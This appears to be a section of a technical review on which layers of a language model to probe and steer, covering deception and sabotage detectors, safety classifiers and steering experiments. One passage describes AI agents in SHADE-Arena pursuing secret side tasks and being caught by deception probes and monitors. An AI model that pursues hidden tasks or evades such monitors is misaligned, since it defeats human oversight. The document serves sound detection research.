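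Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared layers at half, three-quarter and full depth in nine models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* is mainly about false claims that two models both accept. For each pair of models, they trained a detector on both models' activations. It ranks the claims that both models' truth probes accepted by how likely they are to be false. They tested the detector on the dataset it was trained on and on a dataset not used in training. They also tried a ranking that needs no further labels and treats a claim as more doubtful the closer either probe's score is to its threshold. The figures below are AUROCs.

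| Test | Truth probe | Half depth | Three-quarter depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Difference of means | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| Same dataset | Logistic regression | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.733 |
| New dataset | Difference of means | 0.610 | 0.625 | 0.605 |
| New dataset | Logistic regression | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| Distance from threshold | Difference of means | 0.664 | 0.699 | 0.695 |
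| Distance from threshold | Logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.757 |

The half-depth averages cover a slightly different set of cases, because some depths produced too few shared errors to score. Gorbett and colleagues therefore compared each of the two shallower depths with the final layer on the cases where both had a score. Only one of the twelve comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and it favoured half depth by 0.024 (0.002 to 0.049). If depth made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one interval excluding zero.

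Most of these figures measure how well one can find errors that two models share, not how well a single probe detects truth. The figure closest to plain accuracy is how often both truth probes accepted a false claim. It also hardly differed between layers, at 9.9% for the final layer and 10.1% for three-quarter depth.

The prompts may also have improved detection at the final layer. Gorbett and colleagues added "Is this claim true?" and an answer to every claim, and read the activations at the answer. The question makes the claim's truth relevant to the model's output, which could keep information about truth available through the final layer. In ordinary text, the last layers may instead mainly encode information for predicting the next word.

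*RAPTOR* also covers the early layers, and its results depend more on the layer. For each of the seven models, Gao and colleagues' probe was 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points more accurate at the best layer than on average over all layers. The gap was widest for factual statements from the CounterFact dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on these statements was 89.3% at the best layer and 80.3% on average over all layers. Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates these gaps somewhat.

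The best layer can score well above the average for all layers even when the later layers differ little. Over all six datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.3% at the best layer and 83.7% on average. This would happen if the last three-quarters of the layers all scored 88.3% and the first quarter averaged 70%. The real curve is surely less regular, but other results also suggest that differences between later layers are small. Sadeghi and Becker found that AUROC was flat from three-eighths of the depth upward, and Henry's depth-matched control found that moving to a nearby layer made little difference when removing a concept.

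For a detector on familiar data, avoiding the early layers matters most. A full sweep of the layers is still worth running because it takes little compute and shows where performance levels off for the concept being detected.

### What a sweep cannot show

A sweep measures how well each layer separates the labels, but the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the concept. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, every sycophantic reply agrees with the professor, but so do 29% of the candid replies, because the professor is sometimes right. Bajwa and Poesio included these honest agreements so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

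A probe that recognises only agreement could still do fairly well. It would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie them with the 29% that agree, which gives an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. The probe at the chosen layer had a clearly higher cross-validated AUROC of 0.940, so it picked up something more than agreement. On new data about arithmetic, however, the best of the five probes scored 0.879 and three scored below 0.855. If this data has the same mix of replies, those scores are little evidence that the probes detect sycophancy rather than agreement. Bajwa and Poesio say they didn't check for this shortcut. Checking would require comparing sycophantic replies only with candid replies that agree.

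If a probe relies on a shortcut, a layer sweep can lead to the wrong layer. For example, a probe meant to detect agreement with a false claim may instead detect any agreement with the previous speaker, which may be easiest to read at a different layer. The sweep would then find the best layer for detecting agreement in general, and its curve would not show the mistake.

Testing on new kinds of data exposes some of these problems. The deception probes at layer 12 transferred almost perfectly to the AI Liar dataset. As in the training data, the assistant's answer there is word for word the same in the honest and deceptive cases, and only the background differs. The best probe's AUROC fell to 0.706 on a second dataset, Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers use different words.

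Nobody could have predicted this from the sweep, because scores on the training data differed by at most 0.004 across layers 11 to 20, too little to show which layers would transfer well. Bajwa and Poesio tested only layer 12 on the new data, so another layer might have done better on Roleplaying.

They attribute their lower scores on new data to model size, since other groups got better results on the same datasets with 70B models. For high stakes, that is probably not the main reason. On a set of real conversations, their attention probe scored 0.755 and McKenzie and colleagues' scored about 0.96. But when McKenzie and colleagues ran one probe on models of different sizes, its score rose only from 0.887 at 8B to 0.916 at 70B. Those two scores cover McKenzie and colleagues' whole evaluation, and model size may matter more on the real conversations. Still, much of the 0.2 gap could have other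 causes, including the choice of tokens, the smaller training set and the layer.

Changing the data generally affects a probe's AUROC more than changing the layer does. In Gorbett and colleagues' table, testing on a new dataset instead of the same one lowers the final-layer AUROC by 0.22 for difference-of-means probes and by 0.05 for logistic probes, although the two tests don't cover exactly the same cases. Changing the layer never moves a score in the table by more than 0.04.

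Natarajan and colleagues found a similar contrast in Gemma. Probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of ten datasets. The standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689 across the same ten datasets. Such probes fall below chance on some kinds of deception.

One remedy is to choose the layer using data that differs from the training data. With several sources of examples, each fold of the cross-validation can hold out a whole source, so that each layer is judged by how well its probe works on a source left out of training. With few sources, the result will be noisy even if each has many examples. The final test needs yet another source. McKenzie and colleagues set aside development examples from four outside datasets, which would have suited this purpose, but they used them to choose the type of probe and chose the layer using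 the synthetic training data.

### What developers of deployed probes report

The Gemini paper comes from Google DeepMind, which has put probes into its public chatbot to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues probed activations from the layer halfway through the model and don't report testing others. They focused on how the probe combines information across tokens, because an attack can be a few lines in a prompt of nearly a million tokens.

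How the probe combines tokens made a very large difference. At the same layer, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, while the selected probe, which takes the highest score over short windows of tokens, missed 3%. Without a sweep of layers, we can't tell from the paper whether the middle layer is best, but a better layer could lower that miss rate by at most 3 percentage points, compared with the 96-point difference between the two probes.

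Kramár and colleagues searched over another arbitrary choice, the random seed that sets a probe's starting weights. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. The best type of probe improved on the simple linear one by more than 0.03.

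The seed with the lowest validation error was often far from the best on the test data, and for one type of probe it was slightly worse than a typical seed. The validation and test data were deliberately different in kind, so the best seed on one was not necessarily the best on the other, and the same can be true of layers.

In work published by Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues studied detectors for prompts in which users seek help with biological weapons. In early experiments, the quality of linear probes stayed high right up to the final layer, so they tried retraining only the last part of the model as a classifier. Retraining just the last layer worked about as well as retraining the last two, four, eight or sixteen, which suggests that most of the information the detector needed was still present near the end of the model.

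A later system avoids choosing a layer by reading all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the detector that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. The detector begins with a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get around the safeguards, this probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation of their study.

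## Reading several layers at once

A detector can read several layers at once instead of only the layer that scored best in a sweep. It can handle drift in the concept's direction if it has a separate probe for each layer and combines their scores, because each probe can use a different direction. Averaging the activations before probing limits the detector to one direction for all the layers.

### Ways to combine layers

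The simplest method trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the probes' scores. Each probe learns the concept's direction at its own layer, so the scores can still be averaged even if that direction reverses between two layers.

Another method takes a weighted average of the activations and applies one probe w to the result:

w·(α₁h(1) + α₂h(2) + …) = α₁ w·h(1) + α₂ w·h(2) + …

The right-hand side shows that this reads every layer along the same direction, w. The weights α only change how much each layer counts, and since they are usually positive, they can't correct a reversal.

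Suppose the class means differ by (1,0) at one layer and (0,1) at another, with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. A probe on either layer alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging the activations gives a class difference of (0.5,0.5), which is shorter by a factor of √2, but the noise's standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the AUROC stays at 0.76. Averaging the scores of two probes, one per layer, raises it to 0.84. If the second difference were (−1,0), averaging the activations would cancel the class difference, while averaging the probe scores would still give 0.84.

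Researchers can also join the activations of all the layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it. Each layer has its own weights, as with separate probes, but the weights are trained together, so the probe can use one layer to cancel noise in another. The all-layer linear probe used to safeguard Claude Sonnet 4.5 works this way.

Finally, one can extract a few features at each layer and train a single classifier on all of them. The classifier's only inputs are the feature strengths, so the layers don't need to share coordinates.

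### Averaging helps only if the layers make different errors

Define a probe's error on an example as the gap between its score and the average score for that example's class. Suppose two probes separate the class averages equally well, and their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r. The error variance of their average score is

(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + r)/2

Averaging the scores from two layers halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but removes only 5% of it if the errors have a correlation r of 0.9. With n layers, the variance is σ²(r + (1 − r)/n), where σ² is the error variance of a single layer, so it never falls below rσ² however many layers one adds. The table shows the effect for layers that each have an AUROC of 0.85, assuming bell-shaped scores.

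| Error correlation r | Variance with two layers | AUROC with two layers | AUROC with six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ² | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | σ² | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Two layers' probes can make the same errors even when the cosine between their directions is low. If the blocks between the layers only rotate the whole space, the directions can be at right angles while their probes still agree on every example's score. The correlation r between the probes' scores should be measured on held-out examples, separately within each class. Pooling the classes would inflate r, because both probes score most positives above most negatives.

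A weak layer can also make the average worse. If two probes have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than the better probe's. Weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the variance to 0.8. This is the reason for dropping weak layers or learning a weight for each one.

### Gains over a single layer

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) learned these weights in two stages. They first trained a predictor at each layer and extracted the directions that most affected its output. They then measured each activation along its own layer's directions and trained a second predictor on the measurements from all layers together. The second predictor can also correct a reversal by giving a layer a negative weight.

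At both stages they tried linear regression, logistic regression and a nonlinear method called a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly fits a predictor and then rescales its inputs to emphasise the directions that most affect its output. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Benchmark | Best single layer | Best combination |
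|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucination), accuracy | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, directions transferred to general text | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| FAVA (hallucination), accuracy | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild (risky queries), accuracy | 70.2% | 66.7% |
| ToxicChat (toxicity), F1 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests), F1 | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| TruthGen (truthfulness), F1 | 0.887 | 0.890 |

The gains range from none to substantial. The reported uncertainties on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are 3 to 6 points, about as large as the differences. The comparison is also slightly biased towards the combinations, because the table shows the best of five combinations but the best of only three single-layer predictors.

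Comparing logistic regression at one layer with logistic regression at both stages removes that advantage. Combining layers then adds 0.7 points on HaluEval and 3.6 on FAVA, but loses 1.2 on HaluEval-Wild. The gain is much larger, from 71.0% to 81.8%, when the directions come from question answering and the test uses other kinds of text. This fits the finding that sweeps often don't identify which layer will work on new data, since a combination doesn't depend on any one layer transferring well.

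*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports larger AUROC gains of 29% on a test about insider trading and 78% on a test called Harm-Pressure Knowledge. If these percentages are relative, the single-layer probe scored at most 0.56 on the second test, because AUROC can't exceed 1. Averaging equally weak layers could hardly produce such a gain, since going from 0.53 to 0.94, for example, would take more than 400 layers with independent errors. The ensemble probably included layers that worked much better than the single-layer probe.

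In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built detectors from short logical rules over SAE features, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". On 24 tasks in Gemma-2-9B, the rules averaged 72.8% accuracy using features from the last token at layer 20, 77.1% using the last token at all 42 layers, and 79.3% using every token at all 42 layers.

The single-layer comparison used layer 20 for every task, so some of the 4.3-point gain from using all layers may come from tasks where another single layer would have done better. The best of five ordinary probes, which read the full activations but only for the last token at layer 20, reached 83.8%, while the most accurate type of rule reached 80.5% with access to every layer and token.

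### Learned weights over tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained detectors that select both tokens and layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, they combined the tokens at each layer into one vector, then combined the resulting 29 vectors (28 layers plus the token embeddings) and applied a linear classifier to the result.

Of the three methods tested for combining vectors, self-attention had the highest F1 on ToxicChat, at 84.5%. A learned weighted average reached 80.5%, and fixed pooling, which takes the mean or maximum of each coordinate, reached 73.5%. The ranking was the same in two other models and after training on a different safety dataset.

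Drift could explain part of this ranking. Pooling and the weighted average leave each layer's vectors in their own coordinates, while the attention probe has a separate module at each layer that can convert the vectors before the probe combines them. But the attention probe also has about 350 times as many parameters as the weighted average and can compare tokens. The ranking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of drift.

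For toxic prompts, the weighted average drew on layers 17 to 28, and no layer dominated. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as evidence that information about safety is spread across layers, but the formula for the weights almost guarantees that no layer will dominate. It limits each layer's score to between −1 and 1 before converting the scores to weights, so no layer's weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another's. With 29 vectors, none can receive more than 21% of the total weight.

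The closest single-layer comparison is with published results for SentriLlama, which cuts the same model off at a chosen layer and trains a classifier there. SentriLlama was about half a point more accurate than the attention probe on two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2, but 5.5 points less accurate at telling several emotions apart. The two systems also read tokens differently, so the extra layers may not explain the 5.5-point gap.

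### Detecting sabotage and deception

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of multi-layer probes for deception. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know to be false, and trained probes to tell the two halves apart. They then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces. Every agent had an ordinary task, and in half of the runs it also had a secret one. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "No." and "Yes."

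All the probes use the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The linear ensemble trains a logistic probe at each layer and averages their outputs, leaving out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher. A probe that always outputs 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so the rule removes only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. The highest loss was 0.51, so the ensemble averaged all six probes and the results don't test the rule.

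A second ensemble replaces each logistic probe with a small neural network. The other two probes train on all six layers together. The covariance probe joins the layers' activations at each token, compresses them, and uses their average and covariance across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

On most of the larger models, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the neural ensemble and 0.98 for both joint probes. The differences are clearer at a threshold with 1% false alarms. The table shows the share of steps each probe caught from the start of the agent's secret task onward.

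| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Neural ensemble | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Axial (joint) | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| Covariance (joint) | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On held-out transcripts of the same kind as the training data, probes trained on all layers together had AUROCs above 0.997 in both models, while the six single-layer linear probes averaged 0.923 in Kimi K3 and 0.969 in Nemotron-3 Ultra. On agents, training on all layers together was still much better in Kimi K3 but clearly worse in Nemotron.

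These averages are the study's most direct evidence about single layers, but they show how a typical layer did, not the best one. The results also don't show how much reading six layers improves on reading one. The joint probes read every token of the last exchange, while the ensembles read only one token, and the choice of tokens can matter far more than the choice of layer. The ensembles' training settings may also have hurt their performance, since their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate tried. Giving the joint probes only the last token would separate the effect of joint training from the effect of reading more text.

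The approach worked well as a detector. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

### What the extra layers cost

Reading more layers means fitting more weights. In Kimi K3, a linear probe has 7,169 parameters at one layer and 43,014 over six, while the joint probes have 5.5 and 8.1 million. Those sizes are reasonable with 150,000 transcripts, but many concept datasets have only a few hundred examples. Joining all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B gives a vector of 131,072 numbers, and with so little data a joint probe can fit the training set in many different ways. Averaging separate probes is safer because each one fits only its own layer.

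Storage grows with the number of layers and tokens saved. At two bytes per number, storing activations for one token per transcript at one layer of Kimi K3 takes 2.3 GB for the 163,016 transcripts. Six layers take 14 GB, and six layers with 50 tokens per transcript take 700 GB.

A linear probe on joined activations doesn't have to store them all when it runs as a detector. Its output is a sum with one term per layer, so it can add each term as the layer runs and then discard that layer's activations. In Spanioli and David's tests with 1,000 detectors reading many layers, the model ran at 95 to 96% of its normal speed with logistic probes that did this, and at 80 to 85% with neural and SAE probes on all 42 layers.

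In Meyoyan and Del Corro's measurements, adding the attention probe raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 88 milliseconds with their smallest separate safety model. Any multi-layer detector also can't produce a result until the model has computed the deepest layer the detector reads, so it can't give a warning as early as a probe at a shallow layer could.

A combined score is also harder to trace to a particular layer. Suppose two layers carry exactly the same signal. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 all give the same score, yet they seem to place the concept at different layers. Real layers are similar enough to cause a milder version of this problem, so a large weight on layer 20 doesn't show that the model represents the concept there. Separate probes avoid this because each score depends on only one layer.

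### When one layer is enough

One layer is usually enough when probes at many layers score about equally well and make nearly the same errors, and the detector will run on text like its training data. On TruthGen, for instance, combining layers changed F1 by less than 0.01 in all three models that Beaglehole and colleagues tested.

Other changes may also help more than adding layers. Natarajan and colleagues found that choosing the best deception probe for each dataset raised the AUROC by 0.108 over their standard probe, while using the best single probe for all datasets raised it by 0.032. The first figure is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Even so, matching a probe to the expected kind of deception looks more promising than adding layers to a probe trained on the wrong kind.

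Reading several layers is most useful when nobody can test in advance which layer will work on the text the detector will be used on. A layer sweep already produces a probe at every layer, so averaging the probes from a few widely spaced layers takes almost no extra work. The single chosen layer is the better choice unless the average beats it by more than the standard error of the difference on held-out data that differs in kind from the training data.

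## Why the best layer for detection can be a poor layer for steering

A probe can detect a concept at any layer whose activations contain information about it, but steering works only if the later blocks carry the added vector through to the output. Researchers still often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, assuming that the concept is also easiest to change there.

Steering with a probe's weights at the layer where the probe is most accurate can fail because of the layer or because of the direction. Both were chosen for detection, so a failure doesn't show which choice was wrong.

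### A test on three multimodal models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested the choice of layer in three models that accept text, audio and images. They collected 375 examples of five emotions, such as joy and anger. To find the best layer for detection, they trained linear probes on the audio or image examples and measured how well the probes classified the text examples.

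The steering vector at each layer was the difference between the mean activations for emotional and neutral examples, with its components along the two directions in which the data varied most removed. It was scaled to 12% of the activation vector's length and added to the activation. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the model's text. Relative depths are in brackets, with 0 for the first layer and 1 for the last.

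| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best depth for steering is stable across architectures, while the best depth for probing is not. Three models are too few to establish this, since three relative depths drawn at random would lie within 0.26 of each other about 17% of the time. MiniCPM also adds little evidence. Steering four of its layers together raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, with an interval that included zero, so its best steering layer may only reflect noise.

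The distance between the peaks also exaggerates the difference between probing and steering. The correlations were all positive, so layers that were better for probing tended to be better for steering too. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues decided to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers as a separation. All three models had a gap that large, but none had a correlation that low.

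In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, which is also the best layer for steering. The best accuracy was about 0.56, so the remaining 5% is about 0.03, which is less than the standard error of about 0.04 for one accuracy measured on 125 test texts. Someone who chose the earliest layer within that error of the best would probably have landed near layer 20 and steered well. Choosing the layer with the exact maximum would be a mistake in this model because the accuracy curve is nearly flat.

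### What the 26-fold gap compares

The paper's main figure is that steering Qwen at its best probing layer was about 26 times weaker than steering in the middle-to-late layers. The figure comes from this comparison, which used 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Same test with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
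| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap (0.549 versus 0.021) compares steering four layers with steering one. Steering at layer 18 instead of layer 27 multiplies the effect by about 7, and steering four layers instead of one multiplies it by another 3.6. Position therefore has the larger effect as a ratio, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that it dominates the gap. In absolute terms, however, changing the layer adds 0.13, while steering four layers adds another 0.40, three quarters of the increase.

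Each of the four layers received a full-strength push. Four pushes as effective as the one at layer 18 would add up to 0.61, close to the measured 0.55, so much of the four-layer advantage may come from the larger total push. A fairer test would give the single layer a stronger push, or compare the options at strengths that have equal side effects on unrelated text.

The ratio is also unstable because the effect at layer 27 could be zero. If that effect were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about 4. Subtracting the effects of the random directions would make the ratio more than 300.

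A sweep over all 28 layers, with 100 generated texts for each emotion, layer and strength, gives better evidence. Steering had the largest effect at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), and had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The last few layers of this model therefore look poor for steering emotions, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

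Results in other models are mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered two speech recognition models. In Whisper, the correlation between probe accuracy for a speaker's gender and the benefit of steering was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for probing but 23 for steering. In HuBERT, the correlation for a speaker's age was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

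In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer where the difference of means best separated the classes achieved a median of 83% of the improvement possible at the best steering layer. The study used the difference of means for both detection and steering. A trained probe usually has a different direction, and steering with it can have less effect even at the right layer.

### The best direction for probing and for steering

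Sadeghi and Becker studied the choice of direction on its own. They used a formula with one adjustable number, λ:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ, scaled to length 1

As before, Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. If Σ has an inverse, λ = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, λI outweighs Σ and the direction approaches that of Δ.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. There, Δ is (1,0), both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8, so the formula gives (1 + λ, −0.8) before scaling.

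| λ | Direction, up to scale | AUROC as a probe | Cosine with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

If the model's behaviour depends only on movement along Δ, the part of a push along the second coordinate does not affect behaviour, even though that coordinate helps the probe. The last column then gives each direction's steering effect relative to that of an equally long push along the difference of means.

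A longer push usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at the same level of disturbance. They measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the push's length, so they interpolated along the square root of the divergence to find each direction's effect at a fixed value.

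The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a relative depth of about 0.44. For truthfulness, the steering effect was how much steering changed the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was how much steering changed the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

Probes worked best when λ was one to three times the average within-class variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much closer to the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means steered both concepts even though it could hardly detect them, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63.

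With λ equal to the average variance, the direction steered truthfulness only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. This is mostly because directions near the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. The limit on side effects also allowed them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times its length.

For sentiment, the same setting at first seemed to steer 76 to 100% as well as the difference of means. But the probe was trained on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the range fell to 22–54%. A direction should therefore come from the kind of text it will be used on.

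The pattern held at other depths. Across three models, two concepts and ten layers, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer at all. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped. The result is unlikely to depend on one choice of layer, although the 60 tests aren't independent, because they share models, texts and neighbouring layers.

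The gap is less clear for some concepts. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know", the probe direction produced 73 to 100% of the increase in abstention on uncertain errors that the difference-of-means direction produced.

### Directions carried to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between the three models. They fitted linear maps on neutral text and used them to transfer probes and steering vectors, each by the rule it requires.

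The carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The carried differences of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own difference of means. The share kept was lower for steering than for probing in 11 of 12 cases.

The gap is probably smaller than this suggests, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and barely reflects losses near the top of its range. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the distance between the classes relative to their scatter, the probes kept 65 to 79% of that separation, and steering did worse than the probes in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance.

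A vector carried over from another model can steer well even when it has a low cosine with the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of about zero or slightly below with Gemma's own difference of means, yet produced 70 to 72% of that vector's steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's difference of means lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a low cosine with it doesn't rule out a shared direction for sentiment. Likewise, a low cosine between vectors from two layers doesn't rule out a shared direction for the concept.

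### How the best depth differs between concepts

The layer sweep shows how differently two concepts can respond in the same model. The table gives results for some of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. AUROC is for the best probe direction at each layer, and the steering effect is for the difference-of-means direction.

| Layer | Truthfulness AUROC | Truthfulness steering effect | Sentiment AUROC | Sentiment steering effect |
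|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From layer 10 to layer 28, the truthfulness AUROC fell by less than 0.01, but the steering effect on truthfulness almost disappeared. Over the same layers, the steering effect on sentiment nearly quadrupled. In Qwen, similarly, the effect on truthfulness peaked at layer 14 of 32, while the effect on sentiment was still rising at layer 28. In Gemma, both effects peaked near the middle, but the effect on sentiment was much stronger in the later layers.

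A likely reason is that the two measures require different amounts of computation after the vector is added. The sentiment measure depends only on the next word, so a vector added at layer 28 can raise the probability of "great" and lower that of "terrible" almost directly. The words that make an answer true differ from question to question, so a vector meant to make answers truthful has to change how the model uses the question, and few blocks remain after layer 28 to do that.

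Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit on side effects at each layer, so the steering effects at different layers are not strictly comparable. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit rose from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28, yet steering at the late layers had almost no effect on truthfulness. If the limit for sentiment also rose, it may partly explain why steering sentiment had a strong effect at late layers.

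In the sweep's six combinations of model and concept, steering with the difference of means at the layer with the highest AUROC gave 68 to 94% of the largest steering effect in the sweep. That layer was therefore a reasonable choice for steering here. A high AUROC was not enough by itself, however, since layer 28 also detected truthfulness well and was a poor layer for steering.

### What later blocks do to a push

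A steering change can lose its effect before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy or sad the story was. Linear probes on the activations predicted these ratings well and worked about best at layer 9.

When Bigelow and colleagues added the weights of a happiness probe at a single layer, the ratings did not change. Probes at later layers detected the intervention at first, but it was no longer detectable after a few layers. When Bigelow and colleagues added probe weights at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect reached the output. They attribute the fading in the single-layer case to later layers correcting the intervention.

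The direction also mattered, because adding the difference of means at a single layer worked. This suggests another explanation, in which the later blocks don't correct the added vector. Suppose the best probe is (1, −0.8) at one layer and (1, 0.8) a few layers later, because the correlation between the two coordinates has reversed. Adding (1, −0.8) raises the first probe's score by 1.64. If the blocks leave the added vector unchanged, it raises the later probe's score by only 0.36, which makes most of the signal seem to have vanished. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), raises both scores by 1.

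One could tell these explanations apart by subtracting the normal run's activations from the steered run's at each later layer. If the difference shrinks, or a component opposite to the push appears, the blocks are undoing the push. If the difference remains but the probe no longer detects it, the probe direction has changed.

The evidence of correction is clearer in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that probes at every layer of two such models could read the fraction of tokens already filled in. They steered by replacing the average activation for the current fraction with the average for another. When they did this at layer 6 of 32 in LLaDA, the fraction that the probes read moved most of the way back to its normal value by the final layers.

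The later blocks can probably do this because they can work out the true fraction again from the blanks still in the input. Pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference. In the early layers, steering had about the same effect as a random vector of equal length. Steering had the strongest effect near the end, at layer 29 in LLaDA and layer 25 of 28 in Dream, where it changed the model's confidence in its predictions as expected. Wang and colleagues found that steering at these relative depths had almost no effect on emotion in Qwen.

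Information elsewhere in the prompt can also limit the effect of steering at one layer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers. They then replaced the activation at the last token with the one from a prompt with the right answers. Replacing it at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at that layer and every later one. One likely reason is that attention in the later blocks still drew information from the shuffled examples.

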